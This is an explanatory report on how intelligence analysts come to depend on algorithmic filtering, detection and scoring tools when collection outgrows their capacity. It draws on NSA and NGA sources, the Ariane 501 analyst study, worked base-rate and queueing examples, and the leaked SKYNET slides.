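# How intelligence analysts come to depend on algorithmic tools when data outgrows their capacity

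## How intelligence is processed and what analytic tools do

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that a government can act on. The information includes intercepted calls and emails, satellite pictures, accounts from human sources, and public sources such as newspapers and social media. An analyst examines this material, compares it with what the agency already holds, and writes down what it probably means. Agencies now collect far more than their analysts have time to examine, so they use software to process the material before it reaches an analyst. Some programs only sort it, while others label the vehicles in a photograph, translate a conversation or summarise documents. An agency depends on such tools once it has built its staffing, pace and procedures around them, so that it could not do the work to the same standard without them.

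Three American agencies appear repeatedly in the public evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and other signals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery and maps. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and writes assessments that draw on every kind of collection.

### From collection to report

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle of about five steps, though critics have long said the actual process is much messier. Natalie Laing, speaking as NSA's director of operations on the agency's podcast episode *How We Found Bin Laden*, listed its steps as targeting, collection, processing, analysis, and reporting.

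Following one email shows how the steps fit together. The best-documented route is through Section 702, a provision of American surveillance law under which NSA compels communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. According to NSA (2014), an analyst first identifies a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to communicate something of intelligence value, and finds an email address or phone number that this person uses. NSA calls this a selector, and it must be a specific identifier rather than a word such as "bomb". The analyst records what intelligence the address should yield and why its user appears to be foreign and abroad, and two senior analysts approve or refuse the request. People make all of these decisions. After approval, the company must supply the messages, which nobody at NSA has yet read.

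The email then goes into a data repository. Some repositories hold the contents of messages, others only metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. Analysts query them by entering an address, a phone number, a term or a range of dates, and the system returns what matches. For many messages, this is the first time a person sees them. Analysts must also review at least a sample of what each selector brings in, soon after collection starts and at least once a year after that, to check that the address still belongs to the right person. A message that no query returns and no sample includes can sit unread until an automatic process deletes it. Under the 2014 rules, messages obtained from the companies' own systems were deleted after at most five years, and internet traffic intercepted in transit after at most two.

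Processing comes between collection and analysis, and Laing called it perhaps one of the most complicated and biggest tasks in the cycle. Technical staff undo the encoding, break the encryption where they can, and set thresholds for what goes forward. In her example from the hunt for Osama bin Laden, a signal connected with his courier was worth following, but the one right next to it, from a local taxi driver, was not. A language analyst then translates the material and has to judge whether the voice is familiar, whether the two people have spoken before, and why they are speaking now, without being able to ask them what they meant. An intelligence analyst fits the result into what the agency knows about the target and writes a report if the information meets a stated government requirement. Several colleagues check the report before the agency releases it.

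Information from these reports often reaches the President. In *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, found that 59% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2024 contained Section 702 information reported by NSA, rising to 63% in 2025.

Satellite images are handled differently. According to NGA (2025), the agency weighs competing requests and directs government and commercial satellites with the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the government's spy satellites. When new imagery arrives, NGA's operations centre checks it for anything that requires action or a prompt message to commanders and officials. Imagery analysts work more slowly. In its certification standards, NGA describes an imagery analyst as someone who exploits the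 picture (reads it closely), does research and arrives at an assessment. Analysts often compare images from different dates. In one example, NGA places three commercial images side by side to document 25 months of artificial reef-building in the South China Sea.

It is harder to say at what stage a person first sees the image. *IC21*, a 1996 congressional study, predicted that exploitation would be the chokepoint for imagery. NGA now runs incoming data through software that sends tip-offs and alerts to analysts, collectors and other systems, so a program may have processed the image and drawn attention to part of it before anybody opens it.

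### What the tools do

The simplest tools filter and rank. A filter holds back items that fail a test. For example, NSA said in 2014 that its procedures for traffic intercepted in transit required, in certain circumstances, an Internet Protocol filter to make sure that the target was overseas. Such a filter works on the numerical addresses of internet traffic. A ranking tool keeps every item but puts them in order, so analysts may never see an item near the bottom of a very long list.

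Detection tools find objects in pictures, video or sound and label them. The standard example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and whose imagery work passed to NGA in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that finds and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes potential targets in satellite or drone video appearing inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm on the same platform can propose and rank the aircraft or weapons available to strike it.

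Linking and scoring tools connect records, such as a phone to a person or a person to an address, and may add a number for how suspicious the pattern looks. Analysts did the linking in the bin Laden case, following years of leads, many of them false, to a courier and through him to a compound in Pakistan. There is little public evidence that agencies do this by machine. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study centred on Britain by the campaign group Privacy International, concludes only that the agencies' AI can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. In the clearest official example, American law requires that at least one agency's procedures allow it to check all foreigners applying to travel to the United States against Section 702 collection. Such a check links an applicant to a record, but nothing in PCLOB's account shows a machine scoring the applicant.

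Translation and summary tools produce a new version of the material, which the analyst reads before the original or instead of it. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, an NSA programme automatically identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, and analysts use it to narrow millions of intercepts to the relevant ones. The CIA's OSIRIS system uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise open-source material and answer analysts' questions about it.

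Drafting tools write text meant for the finished report. The public evidence about them mostly concerns plans. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to help analysts draft reports within the next few years, according to The Cipher Brief. The same article claims that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it names no product and cites no document, so the claim is weak evidence.

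### False alarms and misses

A detector or filter produces a false alarm when it flags something of no interest, and a miss when it fails to flag something that matters. How serious either error is depends heavily on how rare the interesting items are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency collects 100,000 messages and 100 of them are of interest. A tool flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

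| | Of interest | Not of interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are relevant before any filtering, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of relevant items that the tool finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Roughly eleven in every twelve flagged messages are therefore false alarms, although the tool wrongly flags only one irrelevant message in a hundred.

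Precision is this low because the base rate is low. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages were of interest, the same tool with the same error rates would flag 9,000 of them and 900 others, and precision would rise to 91%. A tool tested on a collection with many relevant items can therefore look far more precise than it will be in use.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool in the table classifies 99% of the messages correctly, but a useless tool that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly. NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human detection among the objectives that Maven has helped with. It gives no figures for recall, precision or base rate with that statement, so outsiders cannot work out how many false alarms an analyst faces or how many objects go unnoticed.

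Most tools let operators trade one error for the other by moving a threshold. A stricter setting might flag only 160 messages, 60 of them relevant. Precision rises to 37.5% and analysts have 85% fewer messages to read, but the misses go from 10 to 40. Misses are also harder to discover than false alarms. An analyst discovers a false alarm by opening the message, but nobody opens the unflagged messages. At the original setting, someone who read 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged messages at random would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the ten misses.

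### Reliance, trust and use

Reliance means acting on a tool's output, or on its lack of output, without independent confirmation. Trust is the belief that the tool works well, and a person can have either without the other. A language analyst who thinks poorly of a machine translation but passes it on because forty more calls are waiting is relying on the tool without trusting it. A colleague who admires the vehicle detector but still checks each box against the picture, and searches the rest of the picture, trusts it without relying on it. Use is weaker than reliance. An analyst who runs the detector and then goes through every image exactly as before has used it, but the result does not depend on it.

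The part of that definition about silence is easy to overlook. CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that Maven's software produces. This review catches a yellow box around the wrong object, but it will not catch a missile launcher with no box around it unless the analyst also searches the rest of the frame and the frames without boxes. An agency can therefore have a person confirm every alert and still rely on the tool for everything it did not flag.

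Operational judgement covers decisions that lead directly to action or to a choice not to act. One kind is warning a government that an attack or invasion is coming, as NSA says its intercepts allowed it to do before Russia invaded Ukraine. Another is targeting in the military sense of choosing what to strike and how. At NSA, targeting means choosing whose communications to collect. A third is watchlisting, which puts a person's name on a list that officials check at a border or when they issue a visa. The last is deciding to open or close an investigation. Jon Darby, who led NSA's counterterrorism analysis during the search for bin Laden, recalled plenty of people telling him that bin Laden was dead and asking why he was still spending resources on the search. On the morning of the raid in 2011, he believed that bin Laden was in the compound but would not have bet his annual salary on it.

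### What is public and what stays classified

Agencies publish descriptions of their work, such as the NSA and NGA documents above. These are reliable on procedure and on who does what, but they are written to present the agency well. Oversight bodies add figures and criticism, though their fullest findings often stay secret. PCLOB gave the White House, the agencies and Congress a classified version of its 2026 report with significant additional information. Its *Oversight Reports* page offers only a redacted version of its study of XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data. Outsiders can also draw on leaked documents, procurement notices, court records, press reports and the recollections of former officials. Contractors' demonstrations show what a product is supposed to do, which it sometimes cannot do yet. CSIS points out that a 2023 Palantir video depicted capabilities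 that were still only planned.

Agencies seldom release the details that would settle most questions about dependence: a tool's error rates on live data, the thresholds in use, how often analysts overrule an alert, and which misses were discovered later. Laboratory experiments can measure some of these things because the experimenter knows from the start which items are of interest. However, they use substitute material, and participants do not face an agency's caseload or the consequences of a real mistake.

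## Data overload: when collection exceeds what analysts can examine

Much of the public research on data overload in intelligence comes from a small team of engineers and psychologists who worked with US Air Force analysts in the late 1990s. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, defined it as a condition in which someone finds it extremely hard to pick out the small significant part of a vast body of data and assemble it into a coherent picture. Overload depends on the person's tools and colleagues as well as on the data. The same files might overwhelm a newcomer with a keyword search but give little trouble to a specialist with a good index.

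A large volume of data is not overload in itself. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) describes an Ohio radio telescope that printed its readings as 50 columns of characters, with a new row every 12 seconds. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman marked six characters in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. He could find them because he knew that the readings normally stayed low and knew what pattern a source in the sky would make as it passed through the telescope's beam. Most other people would have seen a mass of numbers and letters.

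Data overload is also different from a shortage of time. An analyst with three reports to read and only ten minutes is rushed but knows what to read, and another half hour would solve the problem. An overloaded analyst might search for an extra day and still not find the right report, or might open it without seeing why it matters.

### Three diagnoses and their cures

People who build software for overloaded workers have understood data overload as clutter, as a workload bottleneck, or as difficulty in judging what is significant. Woods and colleagues argue that each view leads to a different solution.

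Woods and colleagues consider reducing clutter by showing analysts fewer items a failed approach to data overload, mainly because nobody can tell in advance which items are safe to remove. Some display guidelines in the early 1980s even limited how many pixels could be lit at once. To illustrate the problem, Woods and colleagues cite Kabila, an obscure opposition figure in Zaire who surprisingly emerged as leader of the rebels in the civil war of 1997. Reports of his old ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders would have seemed minor before the war but later helped explain his rise. A filter set up before the war would probably have dropped them.

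Analysts face a workload bottleneck when they have more items than they can examine by hand in the time available. The obvious remedy is automation, which either does part of the work or puts the most promising items first. Woods and colleagues accept that many analysts experience this bottleneck, but their objection to the remedy draws largely on aviation, where automation changed pilots' work as well as reducing it. Pilots had to keep track of what the system was doing, and they asked each other why it had done something and what it would do next. These demands often came when the crew was already busiest.

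Woods and colleagues favour the view that data overload is a problem of finding what is significant. On this view, an analyst cannot know beforehand which data will be informative, because the meaning of an item depends on everything else that is going on. Many reports from Zaire said that a town had fallen to the rebels, but the significance differed from town to town. The fall of Lubumbashi was about control of mineral resources, the fall of Kasindi showed that Ugandan allies had crossed the border, and the fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could fight government forces effectively. A program that extracted "town captured" from each report would be accurate every time but would miss these differences. The proposed remedy is to display each item next to whatever gives it meaning, such as earlier events and what the analyst expected to happen, and to keep the rest of the material within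 easy reach.

The argument rests on cases, mostly from cockpits, power plants and space missions, and no experiment in the 1998 report compares the three remedies. Woods and colleagues also relied on the claim that people were the only known system able to focus on what matters as the context changes. That claim was reasonable in 1998 but is less secure now that language models can interpret a report in light of a question, although agencies have not published how often such models make errors on real intelligence.

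### The arithmetic of falling behind

Clutter and significance are hard to put into numbers, but simple queueing theory captures the workload bottleneck quite well. Suppose that λ items arrive each hour, and that c analysts can each examine μ items an hour. Their total capacity is cμ, and their utilisation, the load as a fraction of capacity, is

ρ = λ / cμ

While ρ, the rate at which items arrive divided by the rate at which analysts can examine them, is below 1, the analysts get to everything eventually, but the delay grows roughly as 1/(1−ρ). In the simplest textbook model, items arrive at random and one analyst takes an average of a minute to examine each. The average time an item spends in the system is then 2 minutes when ρ is 0.5, 10 minutes at 0.9, and 100 minutes at 0.99. The delay rises steeply because items arrive in bunches, and an analyst who is almost always busy has little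 spare time to clear one bunch before the next comes. An office that needs prompt warnings therefore runs into trouble well before it reaches full capacity.

Above 1, the backlog grows every hour and some items never get examined at all. Analysts examine cμ items out of every λ, which is a share of 1/ρ, so the share never examined is

1 − 1/ρ

If an agency collects 3,000 items an hour and has ten analysts who can each examine 60 an hour, its capacity is 600 items an hour. The ratio of collection to capacity, ρ, is 5, and 80% of the items go unseen. Doubling the staff to twenty lowers ρ to 2.5, but 60% still go unseen. The agency would need fifty analysts to reach a ρ of 1 and about 56 to reach 0.9.

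The formula gives every item equal weight. If analysts picked their 600 items at random, they would miss 80% of the important ones. Filters and rankings matter so much at this level of load because they can steer analysts towards the important items. The formula also holds μ fixed, but analysts who fall behind can speed up by reading less carefully.

Patterson and colleagues report a real case with similar proportions. Someone asked an analyst for everything he knew about the command and control structures of "Country X" within 24 hours. No analyst had ever monitored that country, so he ran keyword searches in his organisation's database, which returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages in a day. At that rate, ρ is 2.8 and 27,000 documents (64%) would go unopened. Even if he worked all 24 hours, he would have less than six seconds for each of the 15,000, which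 is hardly enough to read them. These figures are one analyst's recollection and estimate, and nobody recorded what he missed.

### The Ariane 501 study

To see what analysts do in this position, Patterson and colleagues observed ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, working on the same problem. Each had to prepare a short spoken briefing on Ariane 501, the European rocket that exploded about 30 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996, and explain when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate consequences were. The rocket failed because software reused from the slower Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's horizontal velocity. The analysts had some related expertise, but none could fully answer the question without looking things up.

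The analysts worked in sessions of three to four hours, with about 2,000 reports from the press and trade journals and a basic keyword search tool similar to the ones they used at work. About 60% of the reports dealt with the accident, 35% gave background and 5% were irrelevant. The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative. Some other reports contained mistakes, particularly those written in the first days after the explosion. The analysts thought aloud, and the researchers later checked each briefing against 20 points, marking each as accurate, vague, inaccurate or not mentioned.

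The results exclude two analysts. One investigated a different satellite failure, either by mistake or by preference. The other would not complete the task without a printer because he compared documents side by side on paper and marked the discrepancies.

The remaining eight worked in much the same way. They ran a keyword search, narrowed it until the list looked manageable, chose some documents to open by their titles and dates, and based the briefing on one to four of them.

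| Analyst | Relied on any of the nine best documents | Minutes spent | Documents in final search | Documents opened | Inaccurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 73 | 161 | 29 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 68 | 169 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 96 | 419 | 28 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | 73 | 66 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 24 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | No | 32 | 184 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | No | 27 | 194 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 44 | 29 | 4 | 1 |

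The four analysts who relied on at least one of the best documents took 78 minutes on average, opened 22 documents and made no inaccurate statements. The other four took 32 minutes, opened 7 and averaged 1.5 inaccurate statements. They probably didn't stop because they ran out of time, even allowing for instructions and interviews in the same session. Analyst 6 explained that, from the remaining titles, it did not look as if anybody would have a different opinion.

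Poor searching explains only part of this. Analyst 9 searched for words close to those in the question, such as "satellite", "lost" and "rocket", and got 29 documents that included none of the nine best. Analyst 8's search returned eight of the nine, but the twelve documents that analyst opened included none of those eight. The titles helped little. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little in it, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of the nine. All eight analysts missed some of the best documents without knowing it, since search results don't show what the search missed.

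The inaccurate statements came about in three ways. Some rested on assumptions that are usually right. One analyst said that insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but these were uninsured. Other statements repeated an error in a document. The rest had once been true. Analyst 6 reported that the scientific programme behind the satellites was finished. A project scientist had said so the day after the accident, but seven months later the press was reporting that all four satellites would be rebuilt. Checking a claim against a second independent source should catch most errors of the first two kinds, but it will not reliably catch outdated information, because two early reports can agree and both be out of date.

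The analysts knew how to check whether independent sources agreed. They described printing documents and going through them with highlighter pens, one theme at a time. During the task they dropped these checks or greatly reduced them, and they said they tended to do the same at work when the load was high. Nearly all of them then made at least one mistake, such as forgetting where a fact had come from or counting two reports from the same source as confirmation. Analysts 6 and 7 read the same two conflicting accounts of why the rocket had swivelled. Analyst 7 noticed the conflict and chose the better source, but analyst 6 showed no sign of having noticed it. The study's most useful finding on dependence may be that these experienced analysts gave up independent confirmation before any algorithm had offered them an answer.

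The study had only eight analysts, and the researchers divided them into two groups afterwards, based on what they had done. It therefore shows that longer reading, better documents and accuracy went together, but not that one caused another. Patterson and colleagues considered nine other explanations, including search skill and knowledge of the subject, found little evidence for them and settled on persistence. The link between document choice and errors is also weaker than it appears from the averages. Analyst 8 relied on none of the best documents but made no inaccurate statements. Even if analysts' errors had nothing to do with which documents they used, the three who made errors would fall into the same group of four about one time in seven.

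The study also had no comparison group with a small file, so it cannot show how many of the errors resulted from overload. Its database, in which 60% of the documents were on topic, was much easier to work through than a stream of intercepts is likely to be. The study is good evidence of how experienced analysts can go wrong under these conditions, but poor evidence of how often they do.

### Volume and staffing

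No agency publishes figures for both arrivals and analysts' capacity that cover the same material and year, so outsiders cannot calculate ρ for a real office. The public figures are scattered and mostly concern NGA.

The clearest official count dates from 2018. In *GEOINT 2018 Symposium*, a speech he gave as NGA's director, Cardillo (2018) said that the agency had taken in more than 12 million images in the past year and generated more than 50 million indexed observations from them, 75% of which algorithms had produced. During his time as director, the US government news site Federal News Network reported that NGA had about 14,000 employees and that Planet Labs, one of its commercial suppliers, took 1.5 million satellite pictures a day. That is about 107 pictures a day from one company for every NGA employee, analyst or not. Cardillo recalled that when he started in the 1980s, "either a human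 exploited it, or it didn't get exploited."

More recent numbers are vaguer. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says NGA took in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, or about six billion a day, but it gives no source and does not define a data point. In Via Satellite's *Show Daily 2025 Day 2 Issue* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, spoke of a growing number of terabytes coming from space over the next eight years. In remarks on the same subject covered by AFCEA, a defence and electronics association, he declined to give the percentage increase and called it only "substantial over the next decade". Demand for the agency's kind of intelligence had also risen sharply over the past year, NGA's deputy director Brett Markham said in May 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

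*Drowning In Data* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal by a former Army intelligence analyst, refers to tens of thousands of analysts across all the American agencies but gives no source for the figure. Public evidence therefore shows only that collection has grown enormously, and nothing in it suggests that the number of analysts has grown at the same rate.

The most quoted figure, that NGA would need millions of analysts to look at its imagery by hand, comes from a speech Cardillo gave in San Antonio on 5 June 2017. According to the prepared text, NGA's *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), the agency would need eight million imagery analysts to manually exploit the commercial satellite imagery it expected to have over the next 20 years.

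The claim became broader as people repeated it. In Trajectory's *Riding the Data Wave*, a magazine account of the same speech, Cardillo refers to "all of the imagery we'll collect", without the word "commercial". The word is also missing from NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, the text of a talk he gave in Utah later that year. In 2018 he described the eight million as his own projection and joked that the agency would be short by roughly 7.999 million. Federal News Network gave the number as six million and wrote that NGA had "crunched the numbers".

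If it did, the calculation is not in any of these speeches. They also omit how long an analyst would spend on an image, how many images the agency expected, and whether the eight million would all work at once. At Planet's output at the time, eight million analysts would mean about five people for every picture taken each day. The estimate must therefore assume vast growth, very slow and thorough examination, or a great deal of imagery from other companies. Cardillo quite likely had vast growth in mind, since he said in the same speech that there might be a million times more geospatial data within five years. He was also asking an industry audience to help NGA automate. The number is best read as a way to emphasize that hiring could not solve the problem, and it cannot be used to measure the shortfall.

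### Four possible responses

When ρ is above 1, an agency can hire more analysts, collect less, examine only a sample, or automate.

Hiring raises c, but the worked example shows how slowly that helps when the gap is large, and new staff contribute less than experienced ones. Patterson and colleagues estimate that becoming an expert analyst takes about seven years. At the Air Force's National Air Intelligence Center, 30% of the analysts would be eligible to retire within five years. Many of their replacements would be military personnel on postings of three or four years, who would spend most of the first year waiting for a security clearance. An office like that can lose capacity even if its headcount stays the same. Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, add that organisations traditionally coped by giving each person part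 of the data to watch continuously, but those under pressure to save money were replacing this approach with experts on call. The article in Small Wars Journal claims that even targeted hiring surges would do little to solve the problem today. It offers no figures, though the arithmetic is consistent with its claim.

Collecting less lowers λ, but the agency has to give up material before knowing its value, as with the early reports on Kabila.

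Analysts who sample leave most items unread and try to choose sensibly which ones to read. A random sample works well for some purposes, such as NSA's reviews of its selectors, where a few messages may show whether an address still belongs to the right person. It works badly for finding rare items, because it misses them at the same rate as everything else. The Ariane analysts instead sampled by keyword and title, which can work better than random sampling but doesn't let analysts estimate what they missed.

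Automation either raises μ, by doing part of the work on each item, or reduces the number of items that reach a person. In the 2017 speech, Cardillo said that NGA's goal was to automate 75% of its analysts' tasks. His example was Beachfront, a tool that drew the coastline of a river delta in less than six minutes, when an analyst would have needed five hours. A year later he said that an expert still approved each report in a trial of automatic reporting, but that NGA would remove this step once it had set rules and acceptable accuracy levels. NGA has continued in this direction. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) describes the new director, Lieutenant General Michelle Bredenkamp, as having plans for the agency's mission, transformation and workforce that are all "enabled by artificial intelligence".

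According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, analysts using Maven's computer vision sorted through 40% more sensor imagery in a year than before. This is the agency's own figure, and it measures throughput but does not measure what the analysts or the software missed. In the worked example, a 40% gain would take the ten analysts from 600 items an hour to 840 and cut the unseen share from 80% to 72%. If collection doubled in the meantime, the unseen share would rise to 86%.

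Automating three-quarters of the work would do far more. If it cut the time per item from 60 seconds to 15, the ten analysts could handle 2,400 items an hour, as many as forty could without automation, and only 20% would go unseen. But this assumes that nobody spends time checking the software's output. If checking took 30 seconds an item, the ten analysts would handle 800 an hour, 73% would go unseen, and most of the gain would be lost.

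## Delegated selection: when software decides what analysts see

An overloaded office doesn't have time to check everything its software has processed. Delegated selection, in which the software chooses which items analysts see, can save most of the time that checking would take. It also makes analysts depend on the tool in a new way, because they can correct its mistakes only on the items they see.

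### Advice and selection

Suppose an imagery analyst opens a photograph in which a detector has marked one object as a possible missile launcher. She can zoom in, compare the picture with last month's and reject the suggestion, so the decision is still hers. Now suppose the detector went through 5,000 photographs overnight and put 40 of them in her queue. She can check those 40 as before, but the detector has already screened out the other 4,960, which she has not seen and so cannot judge.

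An analyst who distrusts an adviser can ignore it. If she distrusts a tool that selects for her, she can be more suspicious of the 40 photographs, which will get rid of some false alarms but won't bring back a single miss. Say that she would recognise 90% of the relevant items she opened, and that the tool's recall is 60%. If she opens everything and uses the tool as a second opinion, the two together could catch

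1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.6) = 96%

of the relevant items, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. If she opens only what the tool flags, they catch

0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

Even a perfect analyst could not get above 60% this way. Nothing in the second formula depends on what she thinks of the tool.

A sceptical analyst could bypass the tool by querying the database herself or by reading a sample of what it discarded. Both take hours away from the queue. The analysts in the Ariane study dropped checks they believed in when their workload was high, and a sceptic might well do the same. A query also runs on software, and a search tool that fails to connect two records can hide one of them as effectively as a filter.

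A ranked list also works as a filter if the analyst's shift ends before she has read all of it. If she has reached only the 200th of 5,000 entries, the length of her shift has set the cut-off.

The Cipher Brief describes analysts using NSA's translation software to narrow down intercepts. When they do, the software also determines what counts as relevant. NSA wants more help like this. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". Analysts might still see everything, or only what the software passed on.

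### How a score becomes an alert list

The software first turns each item into a set of measurements, known as features. For a phone, these might include how many towers it connects to in a week and how often its owner switches it off. A model trained on past examples combines the features into a score, which is higher the more the item resembles those examples. The system sorts the items by score, and somebody chooses a threshold. Every item above the threshold becomes an alert and joins a queue. A reviewer opens each alert and either dismisses it or passes it on for investigation.

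In principle, the threshold should depend on what a miss would cost. If p is the probability that an item is relevant, R the cost of reviewing it and M the cost of missing a relevant one, then a review is worthwhile when

p > R / M

If one miss does as much harm as 10,000 wasted reviews, analysts should open anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being relevant.

In practice, the number of reviewers probably determines where the threshold is set. A manager whose team can handle 1,000 alerts a day can move the threshold until about 1,000 items lie above it. The manager knows the size of the team, but nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a missed attack, and many models produce scores that are not true probabilities. A threshold that is too low also causes a visible backlog within a day or so, while one that is too high may never cause any visible trouble.

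Agencies don't publish how they set thresholds in software, so this is an inference. We have better evidence about comparable rules that people apply. Saunders (2023) chaired the public inquiry into the 2017 bombing of a concert in Manchester and reported its findings in *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*. Witnesses from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told him that investigating everyone who came back from Libya would have been impractical. MI5 therefore required particular indicators before it treated a return as a concern. One officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" applying this rule, while a more senior one called it a "relief" to have a clear policy. Saunders judged the threshold too high and found that pressure on resources appeared to be at least one reason for MI5's approach. Victims' families also argued that the threshold was too high for Prevent, a government programme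 meant to keep people from being drawn into terrorism. A senior police officer replied that lowering it would take significant extra resources.

### What happens when the volume rises

Suppose that an agency collects 1,000,000 items a day, that 100 of them are relevant, and that its staff can review about 1,000. Assume also that, at the chosen threshold, the tool has a recall of 60%, meaning that it flags 60 of the 100 relevant items, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one irrelevant item in a thousand. It then produces about 1,000 false alarms and 60 correct alerts, slightly more than the staff can review.

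The volume then rises tenfold, but the number of relevant items stays at 100, as could happen if the agency added a large new source that contained nothing of interest. At the old threshold, the tool would produce 10,060 alerts a day. To bring the number back to about 1,000, the agency has to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. The stricter threshold also excludes some relevant items, because their scores overlap with those of irrelevant ones. In this example, recall drops to 30%.

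| | 1 million items | 10 million items, old threshold | 10 million items, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Recall (assumed) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Relevant items flagged | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Total alerts | 1,060 | 10,060 | 1,030 |
| Relevant items not flagged | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Relevant items reviewed, if staff open 1,000 alerts at random | 57 | 6 | 29 |

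The fall to 30% is assumed, but a drop of that size is fairly ordinary. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant items follow bell curves of the same width, a tool with 60% recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has about 35% recall when that rate is lowered to 0.01%.

Given its staff, the agency is right to raise the threshold. At the old threshold, reviewers picking alerts at random would find 6 relevant items a day instead of 29. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would amount to raising the threshold. Keeping recall at 60% would take either a better model or about ten times the staff.

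The reviewers might hardly notice the change. They receive 1,030 alerts a day instead of 1,060, and the share that proves relevant falls from about 6% to 3%. A careful reviewer could spot the drop, but a quiet month would look much the same. The tool now misses 70 relevant items a day, up from 40.

The result is not much better if the relevant items also increase tenfold, to 1,000 a day. Precision does not fall, but the old threshold would produce 10,600 alerts, still about ten times what the staff can handle. The stricter threshold would produce 1,300 alerts and miss 700 of the relevant items.

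The cost rule gives a very different answer. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 wasted reviews, an item picked at random was borderline worth reviewing even before the increase, because one in 10,000 was relevant. Any item with an above-average chance of being relevant deserved a review, and there might have been hundreds of thousands of them. The limit of 1,000 came entirely from the number of reviewers.

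### SKYNET

The most detailed public example of a scoring system in intelligence is now fourteen years old. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) consists of 20 leaked NSA slides from June 2012 about an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from mobile phone records. The records covered about 55 million phone identifiers ("selectors") that NSA had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysis used only metadata, such as where a phone had been.

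Analysts often start with a known phone and trace whom it calls. SKYNET's developers instead looked for different people who used their phones in similar ways. They computed 80 features for each phone and found that known couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani users, judging by the number of cell towers their phones had used. A second deck, The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists other behaviour of interest, including repeatedly visiting certain places, often changing SIM card or handset, often switching the phone off, and only receiving calls. According to ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a summary of that deck by the American Civil Liberties Union, analysts triaged the results after the automated stage.

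The developers had only seven examples of known couriers to learn from, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. To test a model, they trained it on six pairs and checked how highly it scored the seventh, repeating this for each pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

Their first model averaged the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. The next was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They then trained it on more phones, taken from NSA reports that contained the word "courier". The slides give each model's false-alarm rate at a threshold where it missed half of the known couriers. The third column below applies that rate to all 55 million phones.

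| Model | False-alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Equivalent number of phones out of 55 million | Phones in the top 500 that NSA was already targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The developers wrote that their algorithms could find couriers at very low false-alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". Like the agency in the example, they had accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. Even so, the best model would have flagged about 4,400 innocent phones. Nobody outside NSA knows how many couriers there were, so outsiders can't calculate the model's precision. If there were, hypothetically, 100 couriers, about one flagged phone in ninety would have belonged to one.

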